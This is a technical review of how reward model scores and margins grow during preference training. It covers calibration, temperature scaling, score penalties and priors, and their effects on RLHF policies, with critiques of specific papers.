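The usual single pass over the data is a form of early stopping. OpenAI reported that the reward model for InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model, overfitted when trained for longer. Annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, so each response appeared in several comparisons. Shuffling these comparisons caused overfitting even within a single pass, so OpenAI put all comparisons for a prompt into the same batch.

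*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) and *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) both continued the practice of training reward models for one epoch. *Command A* reports a collapse in the second epoch, which suggests that larger models haven't removed the problem.

Besides reducing the number of steps, training for a single epoch limits the margins because the network has not yet seen the labels in each new batch, so the loss on that batch is effectively a held-out loss. If the margins become too large for the actual rate of disagreement, misranked pairs in the next batches produce large gradients that shrink them. In later epochs, the network may have memorised the labels, in which case this correction disappears.

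This correction requires labels that sometimes disagree. With gold labels like those of Gao and colleagues, new batches contain few contradictions, so the margins can grow throughout the first epoch. A larger dataset then leads to larger margins simply because it provides more steps.

### Head, hidden states and angle

A reward model's score is the product of its scalar head w and the last token's internal representation, or hidden state, h. The margin is therefore

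Δ = w · (h⁺ − h⁻) = ‖w‖ · ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖ · cos ψ,

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the hidden states for the preferred and rejected response and ψ is the angle between w and their difference. A margin can thus grow because the head becomes longer, because the hidden states move apart, or because their difference aligns better with the head.

Hong and colleagues measured the first two factors. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on 51,200 pairs labelled by ArmoRM, a gold reward model. The head's length started at about 1 and stayed within about 2% of that across four random seeds per model. The distance between paired hidden states grew steadily over the single epoch in both 3-billion-parameter models. It also varied more across pairs as training went on, with a long tail of pairs very far apart.

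Hong and colleagues attribute the head's stability to its gradient, which has size σ(−Δ) · ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖. At the start of training, σ(−Δ) is about one half, but the hidden states are close together. Later, the hidden states are further apart, but σ(−Δ) has shrunk, so the gradient on the head stays limited throughout training.

The short schedule could explain the result equally well. With batches of 128 pairs, one epoch has 400 steps, and the learning rate for these models started at 5 × 10⁻⁶ or less and fell linearly. An optimiser like Adam would move each weight by about 0.001 in total. In a head with 2,000 weights, that would change the head's length by less than 5%, even if every weight moved in the direction that changes it most. Small changes to billions of weights in the rest of the network can move the hidden states much more. The image classifier's last layer doubled in length over thousands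 of epochs, which suggests that the head would grow too if training continued long enough.

Some of the growth in distance also comes from learning. A reward model starts with margins near zero and can't tell good responses from bad ones unless their hidden states differ along the head. Hong and colleagues didn't track the angle ψ, so their measurements don't show how much of the margin growth came from larger distances and how much from better alignment.

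### Does the growth cause poor generalisation?

Hong and colleagues go further and argue that uneven hidden-state lengths are the main reason reward models generalise poorly to new prompts and responses. They call this over-optimization, by which they mean a failure of the reward model itself, not of a policy trained on it. Part of their evidence is the effective rank, which measures roughly how many directions a set of hidden states occupies. To compute it, one divides the singular values of the hidden-state matrix by their sum and takes the exponential of the entropy of the result. If k directions are equally important and the rest are absent, the effective rank is k.

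A published 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series had an effective rank of 23.3 on its training data and 33.8 on the benchmark RM-Bench. Hong and colleagues interpret this increase of about 45% as overfitting, because the model compresses familiar data into fewer directions than unfamiliar data. But the two datasets also contain different kinds of prompts and responses, which alone could change the rank. A model that Hong and colleagues trained with a batch sum-to-zero penalty had nearly the same rank on both datasets, which is evidence against this alternative explanation. However, they did not train the Skywork model, so the two models may differ in more than the penalty.

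In their plots for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, hidden-state lengths lie between about 91 and 93, while the distances between paired hidden states reach tens of units. This suggests that paired states differ mostly in direction, so growing distances between them are weak evidence for a theory about uneven lengths.

A more direct test is to change the loss and check whether generalisation changes as the theory predicts. Hong and colleagues tried three changes to the loss on four models. They measured agreement with the gold model on new prompts, on responses from language models absent from the training data, and on both together.

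- Extra terms that push preferred scores up and rejected scores down should make the problem worse. This loss did worse than the plain one in every test on every model.
- A hinge loss, which is zero once the margin reaches a fixed value, should help. On responses from unfamiliar language models, it did slightly better than the plain loss for both Llama models and worse for both Qwen models.
- Dividing the margin by √(r(x, y⁺)² + r(x, y⁻)²) removes any benefit from scaling up the scores. This loss did worse than the plain one in every test.

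The first result supports the theory, and the other two don't fit it well. The third is hard to interpret, though, because the normalisation also caps the predicted preference at 80%, even when one response is clearly better. Hong and colleagues make a good case that in short training runs the growth occurs in the hidden states, but their evidence that this growth causes poor generalisation is much weaker.

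### Dissimilar pairs receive larger updates

The distance between hidden states also affects how strongly each pair influences training. Xie and colleagues split the size of a pair's gradient into the prediction error, σ(−Δ), and the representation distance, ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖. For the scalar head, the gradient's size is exactly the product of the two. For the rest of the network, a constant times this product gives only an upper bound, under a smoothness assumption. In practice, the distance was a good guide to the factor that multiplies the prediction error in the whole network's gradient. The correlation was 0.93 for a Gemma model, and for a Llama model it rose from 0.68 at the start of training to 0.93.

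Two equally misjudged pairs can therefore produce updates of very different sizes. Xie and colleagues contrast a safety pair, in which one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies, with a coding pair whose responses differ in a single logical error. The hidden states are much farther apart in the safety pair, so it produces the larger update. On RewardBench, a benchmark of labelled response pairs, reasoning pairs had the smallest hidden-state distances and gradients of the four categories.

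The imbalance is even larger for the margins. A step with learning rate η changes the head by η · σ(−Δ) · (h⁺ − h⁻), which raises the pair's own margin by η · σ(−Δ) · ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖². If one pair's hidden states are four times as far apart as another's, its margin initially grows 16 times as fast through the head. This may be one reason reward models lower their loss by enlarging the margins on easy pairs, as Verhoeven and colleagues observed.

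Xie and colleagues' remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the weight

μ / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖,

where μ is a running average of the distance. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The optimiser treats the weight as a fixed number and doesn't try to lower the loss by changing it. After each batch, the new μ is 0.9 times the old value plus 0.1 times the batch's mean distance.

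Suppose μ is 10 and two pairs have distances of 5 and 20 and the same prediction error of 0.5. Under the plain loss, their head gradients have sizes 2.5 and 10. NormBT gives the pairs weights of 2 and 0.5, so both gradients have size 5. The second pair's margin still grows 4 times as fast as the first's through the head, down from 16 times under the plain loss.

The running average μ is needed because the typical distance shifted substantially during training, on both of Xie and colleagues' datasets and with every loss they tracked. Without μ, a general increase in distances would shrink all the weights and act like an unplanned cut in the learning rate. In their ablation, removing μ lowered average RewardBench accuracy from 73.57% to 67.78%, well below the accuracy with the plain loss.

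Xie and colleagues compared NormBT with several other losses on 80,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of public preference datasets. One used the difference between the responses' ratings as a margin term, another used it as a weight on the loss, and a third used label smoothing with ε = 0.1. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in per cent.

| Loss | Gemma 2B, average | Gemma 2B, reasoning | Llama 3B, average | Llama 3B, reasoning |
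|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 72.25 | 75.41 | 74.70 | 71.70 |
| Margin term | 71.23 | 72.98 | 74.15 | 69.97 |
| Rating difference as weight | 72.53 | 78.09 | 74.84 | 72.81 |
| Label smoothing | 69.95 | 72.28 | 74.39 | 72.52 |
| NormBT | 73.57 | 80.71 | 76.96 | 76.93 |

(For the plain loss on Llama, Xie and colleagues print an average of 75.24, but their four category scores average 74.70.)

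NormBT had the best average for both models, mainly because of its gains on reasoning pairs. On a second dataset, Skywork's 80,000 curated pairs, it raised the average from 78.63% to 80.12% for Gemma and from 80.31% to 81.48% for Llama. Across five random seeds on a smaller training set, the average gain was 1.46 points (error 0.61) and the reasoning gain was 5.16 points (error 2.13). Safety accuracy was nearly unchanged.

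The weighting also helped when combined with the other losses. Adding it raised the Gemma average from 71.23% to 72.30% with the margin term, from 72.53% to 73.36% with the rating difference as weight, and from 69.95% to 73.46% with label smoothing. Label smoothing probably gained the most because it reduces every pair's gradient, even when that gradient is already small. Simpler ways of controlling size did little for Gemma. Normalising the hidden state before the head left the average at 72.25%, and limiting the overall gradient raised it only to 72.69%.

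NormBT also did better on three harder benchmarks, with average gains of 1.1 points on RM-Bench, 4.1 on RewardBench 2 and 0.5 on Preference Proxy Evaluations. In best-of-n sampling with up to 402 responses per prompt, reward models trained with NormBT selected responses with higher gold scores than models trained with any of the other losses.

Xie and colleagues trained all these models with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, so the benefit may differ with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. They also warn that a small distance can mean two responses are near-duplicates with an arbitrary label, in which case NormBT amplifies noise. They had removed pairs with identical ratings, which made such cases rarer.

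The accuracy gains provide little information about reward scale, because benchmark accuracy and best-of-n sampling depend only on the order of the scores. NormBT changes how quickly different margins grow but doesn't bound them. Multiplying a pair's loss by a positive weight doesn't change the fact that the loss keeps decreasing as the margin grows, so separable data still have no finite optimum.

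## Measuring reward scale and correcting it with a temperature

Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. It depends only on the signs of the margins, so multiplying every score by ten doesn't change it. That does change the log loss, which is the training loss averaged over held-out pairs. In the earlier example of a reward model that ranks 75% of new pairs correctly, the log loss is 0.56 when all margins have size 1.10. With scores ten times as large, the accuracy is still 75%, but the log loss rises to 2.75 and the predicted probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred rises from 75% to 99.998%.

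### Expected calibration error

Log loss combines ranking errors with errors in scale. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies. One sorts the predictions into bins, for example ten bins of equal width between 0 and 1, and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |f_b − p_b|,

where the sum runs over the bins, n_b of the n predictions fall in bin b, p_b is their mean predicted probability and f_b is the observed frequency of the preference.

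Suppose a reward model gives each of 1,000 held-out pairs a margin of size 2.94, which means a predicted preference of 95% for the higher-scoring response. Annotators choose that response in only 750 pairs. The predicted preference is the same for every pair, so the ECE is |0.75 − 0.95| = 0.20.

This calculation goes wrong if the preferred response always comes first in the data. Every pair then has the outcome 1, and the example model has 750 predictions of 95% and 250 of 5%, all with an observed frequency of 100%. Its ECE is 0.275. A perfectly calibrated model with margins of 1.10 would get 0.375, so the faulty calculation favours inflated margins. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating reward model uncertainty, avoids the problem by counting each pair in both orders, with opposite labels. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*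 (2026), the preferred item always came second, so the plots of observed against predicted frequency cover only half of the probability range.

The labels should also be individual choices, not majority votes. If 60% of annotators prefer a response and the dataset records only the majority, a correct prediction of 60% looks underconfident because the observed frequency is 100%. *DualEval* (2026), which jointly estimates language models' abilities and the difficulty of test questions, gives an idea of the effect's size. Its predictions had an ECE of 0.01 to 0.03 against soft preference targets, but 0.07 to 0.16 after rounding the same targets to wins and losses.

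Using several annotators per pair helps, but *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out that when their number is limited, even a perfectly calibrated model will have some error. If 75% of people prefer a response, the share who prefer it in a sample of five annotators has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. Pooling many pairs in a bin averages out most of this noise.

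### Calibration of current reward models

*RewardUQ* tested four kinds of reward model built on Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Their ECE on RewardBench was mostly below 0.10. However, the hyperparameter search had discarded settings with an ECE above 0.05 on held-out pairs from the training distribution, so reward models tuned only for accuracy may be less well calibrated. A narrow spread of scores doesn't guarantee good calibration either, since the smaller models' predictions clustered around 50% but the few confident ones tended to be slightly too confident.

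*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) examined Bradley-Terry reward models from the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, where the model must pick the one correct response out of four. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strongest for safety and for staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instruction following. Some correlation is to be expected even if all models have the same scale. For example, two models that are always 99% confident have calibration errors of 0.09 and 0.29 if their accuracies are 90% and 70%.

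The formula in their appendix also has a problem. It divides each response's raw score by the sum of the four scores, but Bradley-Terry scores are logarithms of strengths, so it should use their exponentials. For scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the raw formula gives the best response a probability of 40%, while the exponentials give 64%. Multiplying all four scores by ten leaves the raw result at 40% but raises the exponential result to more than 99.9%. If these results were calculated with the printed formula, they contain no information about reward scale.

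### Where the scale can drift

Scale drift can occur between checkpoints, domains, random seeds or rounds of retraining. To detect it, developers need to keep everything else in the comparison fixed.

| Possible drift | What to hold fixed | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Between checkpoints of one run | Held-out pairs and a set of sampled responses | Standard deviation of scores within prompts, median size of Δ, accuracy, log loss, ECE, fitted temperature |
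| Between prompts or domains | The checkpoint | The same numbers for each domain, plus the mean score |
| Between random seeds | Data and settings | The same numbers for each seed, plus the share of pairs that two seeds order differently |
| Between rounds of retraining | An anchor set of old prompts, responses and labels, kept out of training | The same numbers on the anchor set and, separately, on the current policy's responses |

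Some growth in the spread comes from learning rather than drift. The fitted temperature T, the divisor that best calibrates the margins on held-out pairs, helps to distinguish the two. If the spread and T both triple between two checkpoints, the extra spread is drift. If the spread triples but T stays the same, annotators' choices support the larger margins.

The anchor set matters because the policy changes between rounds. If the policy's responses become more alike, their scores move closer together even when the reward model's scale hasn't changed.

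Prompts can also differ in their mean scores. Bradley-Terry training leaves these offsets arbitrary, but they can still be useful. On HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses, differences between prompts account for about a quarter of the variance in human ratings. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) subtracted from each score the mean score of separately generated responses to the same prompt, then kept the top 30% of responses across all prompts. This lowered the average rating of the selected responses for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Developers who select data across prompts should test such a correction before adopting it.

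They also found that retrained runs of one configuration ordered 15% to 19% of within-prompt pairs differently. Rescaling cannot remove these differences because it never changes the order.

### Temperature scaling after training

Temperature scaling divides every margin Δ by a single number T. With the network's weights frozen, T is the value that minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−Δ/T)) on held-out comparisons. In *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2024) credit a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues with using temperature scaling for calibration.

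In the example with an ECE of 0.20, the predicted log-odds are log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 and the observed log-odds are log(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10. The best temperature is therefore 2.94/1.10 ≈ 2.7. Dividing every score by 2.7 lowers the log loss from 0.79 to 0.56 and the ECE from 0.20 to zero. The ranking of the responses stays the same, so best-of-n sampling still selects the same response.

When margins vary in size, the best T satisfies

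Σ Δ · σ(−Δ/T) = 0,

where the sum runs over the held-out pairs. Correctly ranked pairs contribute positive terms, which favour a smaller T, and misranked pairs contribute negative terms, which favour a larger one. The loss is convex in 1/T, so a simple one-dimensional search finds the minimum.

The comparisons used to fit T must be held out. If the model ranks all its training pairs correctly, every term in the sum is positive and the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, so fitting T on those pairs would inflate the scores without limit.

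A larger held-out set gives a more precise estimate of T. In the example, the standard error is about 0.6 with 100 pairs and about 0.2 with 1,000. Plotting the loss over a range of T values shows this uncertainty. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) compared losses over a geometric series of scaling parameters instead of learning a single best value, on the grounds that learning a scale is not representative of learning a reward function.

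### Where one temperature fails

A single temperature can't correct scales that differ between domains. Suppose a reward model predicts 80% for every pair, but annotators agree with it on 95% of coding pairs and 65% of creative writing pairs. With equal numbers of both, the overall agreement is 80%, so the ECE is zero and the fitted temperature is 1. But the coding margins are too small and need a temperature of 0.47, while the writing margins are too large and need 2.2. These errors cancel when the domains are pooled. Thies and colleagues describe the same kind of cancellation for calibration measures that pool predictions with equal probabilities.

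Separate temperatures work if developers can identify each prompt's domain and have enough labels for each domain. They keep the order of responses to any single prompt but can change which responses rank highest across domains.

Unfamiliar responses are harder to handle, because held-out pairs from the old distribution don't contain them. Suppose the model with T = 2.7 also gives margins of 2.94 to pairs from a newly trained policy, but annotators agree with only 55% of those rankings. The corrected model still predicts 75% agreement. Calibrating it on the new pairs would take a temperature of about 15. If annotators disagreed with more than half of the rankings, no positive temperature could calibrate it, because a positive temperature can't reverse the rankings.

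### A temperature inside the training loss

Developers can also include a temperature T during training, so that the loss on a pair becomes −log σ(Δ/T). If nothing restricts the scores, this changes only their scale. For a pair on which 75% of annotators prefer the same response, the margin that minimizes the loss becomes T · log 3 instead of log 3, and dividing by T gives the same predictions.

The temperature does matter if a penalty limits the size of the scores. At temperature T, the same predictions require scores T times as large, so a penalty on squared scores becomes T² times as large.

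It also matters when training starts from small margins and stops early. For one pair with one label, gradient flow from zero now gives

Δ/T + e^(Δ/T) = 1 + t/T².

At t = 100, a model trained with T = 1 has a margin of 4.6 and a predicted preference of 99%. With T = 5, the margin is larger, at 6.5, but the predicted preference is only 79%, so raw scores from runs with different temperatures aren't comparable. With Adam, which largely compensates for the size of the gradient, Δ initially grows at about the same speed for any T, so Δ/T grows about T times more slowly than with T = 1.

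### A learned scale for each pair

Hong, Li and colleagues gave each training pair its own scale τ. Their adaptive preference scaling minimises

−τ · log σ(Δ/τ) + ρτ

over both the reward model and τ, with τ restricted to a range from τ₀ to τ_max. The constant ρ controls how the scales are distributed. The loss comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which optimises for the worst case within a set of distributions. For each pair, a few steps of Newton's method find τ before the reward model is updated. The scales play no role after training, when only the raw scores remain.

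The derivative of the loss with respect to τ is H(σ(Δ/τ)) + ρ, where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of a prediction p. Within the allowed range, the best τ sets this derivative to zero, so it grows in proportion to Δ and keeps the predicted preference constant. If ρ = −0.325, that prediction is 90%. The gradient with respect to the margin then stays at 0.10, whereas under the ordinary loss it falls to 0.007 at a margin of 5. With τ_max = 5, the method's gradient begins to shrink only at a margin of about 11.

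Adaptive preference scaling makes large margins grow faster, and on separable data they still have no finite optimum. Hong, Li and colleagues prove that if the true preference frequencies are known, τ goes to τ₀ for uncertain preferences and to τ_max for clear ones. With τ₀ = 0.1, τ_max = 5 and the same ρ, the optimal margins for preferences of 75% and 95% are 0.11 and 14.7, compared with 1.10 and 2.94 in the Bradley-Terry model. The method exaggerates the difference between weak and strong preferences by design, and its scores are no longer calibrated log-odds.

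In tests on three simulated robots, with preference labels from the true reward, policies trained with this method earned higher returns than those trained with the ordinary loss. For the Ant robot, the returns were 3,177 and 2,918. The reward models' accuracy was about the same, which is good evidence that the spacing of scores affects policy training. About 60% of the scales for Ant reached the upper limit, τ_max, so the choice of that limit probably mattered.

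The language-model experiments used direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so they provide only indirect evidence about reward models. On a summarisation task, the learned scales increased with annotators' stated confidence.

*Labels have Human Values* (2026) instead learns one temperature for each group of annotators with shared values, and averages the temperatures when a label belongs to several groups. If all groups had the same scores, the ratio of two temperatures would show which group's choices are noisier. But the score in this model also depends on the group, so a flexible network could offset a change in a group's temperature by rescaling that group's scores.

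### Scale mismatch when reward models are combined

Researchers often average the scores of several reward models, hoping that their errors cancel. The model with the widest spread of scores has the most influence on the average. Suppose two models prefer response A to response B by a margin of 1, and a third, trained for longer, prefers B by 5. The average margin is −1, so B wins. If the temperature fitted on held-out data is 5 for the third model and 1 for the others, dividing each margin by its model's temperature changes the average to +0.33, so A wins.

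The same happens when developers add scores for different objectives. If helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 5, harmlessness scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, their unweighted sum has a correlation of 0.98 with helpfulness and 0.20 with harmlessness. If retraining then increases the helpfulness model's scale, the balance shifts further toward helpfulness even though the weights are unchanged.

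Scale mismatch also distorts uncertainty estimates. *RewardUQ* measures uncertainty as the standard deviation across ensemble members, and adds a penalty that centres the scores on zero so that arbitrary offsets don't inflate it. Centring doesn't equalise the members' scales. If one member's scores are always three times another's, they rank responses identically, but their standard deviation is 1.4 for a response scored 1 and 3, and 5.7 for one scored 4 and 12. A method that penalises uncertainty would then penalise the response that both members score higher more heavily. Members trained on the same data with the same schedule, as in *RewardUQ*, are less likely to differ this much.

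Dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation, which is also common during reinforcement learning, equalises the spread but gives an unreliable model as much influence as a reliable one. Dividing by a fitted temperature instead shrinks the unreliable model's margins, because annotators contradict them more often. It doesn't determine how to weigh different objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because each score is then measured relative to the noise in judgements of its own objective. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* avoids averaging scores by matching the share of ensemble members that prefer a response to the share of annotators who do. Each member's vote depends only on the order of its scores, so their scale has no effect.

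## Penalties and priors on the scores

A temperature fitted after training rescales scores that have already grown. Developers can instead add a penalty to the training loss, which can give even a pair with a single label a finite best margin. Whether it does depends on what the penalty measures. For a pair with scores r⁺ and r⁻, the squared scores split into two parts:

(r⁺)² + (r⁻)² = ½(r⁺ + r⁻)² + ½Δ².

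A penalty on the squared scores restrains both the sum r⁺ + r⁻, which depends on the arbitrary offset, and the reward margin Δ. Some widely used penalties contain only the sum, so the margin can still grow without limit.

### A squared penalty on one margin

Adding (λ/2)Δ² to the loss on a pair with one label changes its slope to λΔ − σ(−Δ). The best margin is therefore the solution of

σ(−Δ) = λΔ.

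As Δ grows, the left side falls towards zero and the right side rises, so there is exactly one solution. If 75% of annotators prefer the same response, the condition becomes 0.75 − σ(Δ) = λΔ.

| Penalty λ | Best margin, one label | Predicted preference | Best margin, 75% agreement | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 100% | 1.10 | 75.0% |
| 0.001 | 5.2 | 99.5% | 1.09 | 74.9% |
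| 0.01 | 3.4 | 96.6% | 1.04 | 74.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 83.7% | 0.74 | 67.6% |

A small penalty mostly affects the margins that the data don't bound. At λ = 0.01, the single-label margin drops from infinity to 3.4, while the contested margin shrinks by only 5%. At λ = 0.1, the model is clearly underconfident about the contested pair. The single-label margin changes by less than 2 for each tenfold change in λ, so developers don't need to tune λ precisely. They can choose it by log loss on held-out pairs, as they would choose a temperature.

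### Gaussian priors

In Bayesian terms, a squared penalty is a Gaussian prior, an assumption made before seeing any comparisons that scores far from zero are unlikely. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, give each item's score θᵢ an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance v. The most probable scores given the data then minimise

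(1/2v) Σ θᵢ² + the total Bradley-Terry loss.

For two items compared once, this is the penalised loss above with λ = 1/(2v), so λ = 0.1 corresponds to a prior variance of 5.

Fageot and colleagues prove that this objective always has exactly one minimum, at finite scores, even if some items have never lost. The prior limits the spread of the scores and also fixes their offset. The fitted scores sum to zero because a common shift leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged and the sum of squares is smallest when the mean is zero. For ordinary wins and losses, the absolute value of an item's score is at most 2v times the number of items it was compared with. A single new comparison also has a limited effect on every score, which matters for Tournesol, a video recommendation platform that uses the method and has to cope with misclicks.

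In the example from Zhu and colleagues, if option 3 wins its only comparison, against option 1, maximum likelihood puts it infinitely far ahead. With a prior variance of 1, option 3 leads option 1 by only 0.18, and with a variance of 0.5, option 1 leads by 0.11. Unlike a temperature, a prior can therefore correct the order of the scores.

More comparisons weaken the prior's influence. If 100 annotators all agree on a pair, the total loss has 100 identical terms but the prior still counts once, so λ = 0.1 acts like 0.001 and the best margin rises from 1.6 to 5.2. A penalty in each comparison's loss doesn't weaken this way, because repeating the comparison repeats the penalty.

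Other priors also give finite scores. *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons* (Whelan, 2017) checks whether priors proposed for rating sports teams meet requirements such as invariance when teams swap places or when one team drops out. Independent Gaussian priors on the log-strengths meet them, as does a generalised logistic distribution. The logistic prior has the same effect as giving each team equal numbers of fictitious wins and losses against an average opponent, which is similar to Yan's method.

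*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies a squared penalty to the scores of software agents' attempts. It compares an agent's attempts at the same task in small groups and gives each attempt its own Bradley-Terry score. In a group of eight, the method runs only 20 of the 28 possible comparisons, so an attempt can easily go undefeated, and without the penalty its score would be infinite. The method also re-centres the scores after every iteration, but this only fixes their offset.

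### Weight decay

Developers often penalise the reward model's weights instead of its scores. For a linear reward model with a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², the shortest w that gives a pair a margin of Δ has length Δ/‖z‖, where z is the pair's feature difference, so the penalty for that margin is (λ/2)Δ²/‖z‖². With λ = 0.1, a single-label pair fitted alone gets a margin of 1.6 if ‖z‖ = 1 but 5.2 if ‖z‖ = 10. Weight decay limits the spread of scores, but it allows larger margins for pairs whose features are far apart, whether or not the preference is strong.

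The usual weight decay settings may be too weak to matter in a large network. At each step, AdamW's weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the decay coefficient. Over 400 steps with a learning rate that starts at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and falls linearly to zero, a coefficient of 0.1 shrinks the weights by about 0.01%, far too little to offset the growth of the margins. Penalising only the scalar head isn't enough either, because the hidden states can move further apart instead.

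### Limits on the range of scores

*InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a stricter penalty on individual scores. For each score x, the developers added

−log(x + 5) − log(5 − x)

to the loss, with a weight λ. This term is smallest at x = 0 and goes to infinity as x approaches −5 or 5, so on the training responses no margin can reach 10. Its slope is only 0.08 at a score of 1 but 9.9 at a score of 4.9. The developers wanted different reward models to have similar score distributions so that they wouldn't have to retune the reinforcement learning settings for each one. The penalty makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because two models can have quite different spreads inside the same range. It also applies only during training, so a new response can still score above 5.

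*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on graded judgements, with learned thresholds on the margin that separate one grade from the next. It limits the scale of the scores indirectly, through a penalty on the thresholds. The paper proves that without a penalty, scaling the scores and thresholds up together can make the loss arbitrarily small. In its experiments, scores grew throughout training when the penalty weight λ was 0 but stayed bounded when λ was 0.1 or 1. The penalty works because the thresholds and scores share the same unit, so limiting the thresholds also limits the scores.

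### Penalties that only centre the scores

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, penalise the squared sum of each pair's scores:

λ · (r⁺ + r⁻)².

They print the penalty with a plus sign in an objective to be maximised, but their stated aim of moving the sum towards zero requires a minus sign. They wanted to combine several reward models, and the penalty fixes the models' arbitrary offsets, which would otherwise make the median or minimum across models meaningless.

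A penalty on the sum of the two scores does not limit the spread between them. For any margin Δ, the scores Δ/2 and −Δ/2 sum to zero, so the penalty is zero. A pair with a single label therefore still has no finite best margin, and ensemble members can still differ in scale. If one member's scores are three times another's, taking the minimum selects the smaller-scale member's score for good responses (2 rather than 6) and the larger-scale member's score for bad ones (−6 rather than −2).

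Centring can make scores look better separated without improving the ranking. Suppose a model scores the preferred and rejected responses 4 and 2 for one prompt, and −2 and −4 for another. In a combined histogram, the preferred scores (4 and −2) overlap with the rejected ones (2 and −4). After centring, both prompts have scores of 1 and −1 and the groups separate perfectly, although no margin has changed. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses the same penalty in a reward model for mathematical reasoning and cites well-separated score distributions as evidence that it helps. That separation could come from a better ranking or just from smaller differences in average score between prompts.

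*BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for images and text, tested penalty weights from 0 to 0.1 and left the penalty out of its default recipe. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends subtracting a running mean from the scores, which also changes only the offset.

### Batch sum-to-zero regularisation

Hong and colleagues measured how hidden states move apart during training and proposed a penalty, batch sum-to-zero regularisation, to limit this spread. For a batch of B pairs, it adds λr̄² to the loss, where r̄ is the mean score over all 2B responses. They argue that it penalises extreme scores, which would keep the hidden states from spreading.

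The algebra doesn't support this argument. If every preferred response in a batch scores +c and every rejected one −c, the mean is zero and the penalty is zero for any c. The paper's equation for the gradient makes the push on each response proportional to that response's own score. Differentiating r̄² actually gives

∂(r̄²)/∂r = r̄/B

for every score r in the batch. All responses receive the same push, which moves preferred and rejected scores together and leaves the margins alone. Even a single outlier of 100 gets no more correction than its neighbours. (The printed gradient would be right for a penalty on the sum of the squared scores divided by 2B, which does limit the spread.)

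The penalty is also weaker than that of Eisenstein and colleagues, because large positive offsets on some prompts can cancel negative offsets on others. With random batches of 128 pairs, only 1/512 of the variance of the pair sums is added to the expected penalty.

Nevertheless, the penalty usually improved rankings in the experiments with a gold reward model. Hong and colleagues trained each of four models with and without the penalty (λ = 0.001) on the same data. The models trained with it agreed better with the gold model's rankings in 15 of 16 comparisons. The table shows Kendall's τ for new prompts with responses from language models not represented in the training data. Kendall's τ is the share of response pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently.

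| Base model | Plain loss | With batch sum-to-zero penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.507 | 0.521 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.557 | 0.557 |
| Llama 3B | 0.609 | 0.631 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.587 | 0.611 |

The largest gain, 0.024, means that about 1.2% more pairs matched the gold model's order. The gains are small, but the comparison is well controlled.

Hong and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter models on Skywork's curated preferences and tested them on RM-Bench, which varies the style of the responses as well as their quality. The worse response has the more elaborate style in the hard comparisons, and the better response does in the easy ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

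| Penalty λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Skywork's released model) | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

Hard accuracy rises by 7.9 points, easy accuracy falls by 6.5, and the overall score stays flat. This pattern would be expected if the model relied less on style without getting better at judging content. The change may still be useful, since RM-Bench's developers, cited by Hong and colleagues, found that hard accuracy is the best predictor of how well a trained policy performs. Skywork's model may differ in more than the penalty, but the same trend appears across the three models that Hong and colleagues trained, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

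### Effects on the trained policy

For reinforcement learning, Hong and colleagues used RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. They used two responses per prompt, so only the difference between the two rewards matters, and centring the scores can't help the policy directly. Any benefit has to come from changes in the ranking or the margins.

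In one experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy for five epochs with each of the two 3-billion-parameter Qwen reward models, and scored its responses with the gold model. The gold reward stalled in the second half of training with the plain reward model but kept rising with the penalised one. The average proxy reward rose from about 1 to 3 in the plain run and from about −0.75 to 1 in the penalised run. The increases are similar in size but start from different levels, as expected from the algebra for a penalty that acts only on the offset. Since both runs used β = 0.05, a difference in reward scale is unlikely to explain the better gold reward.

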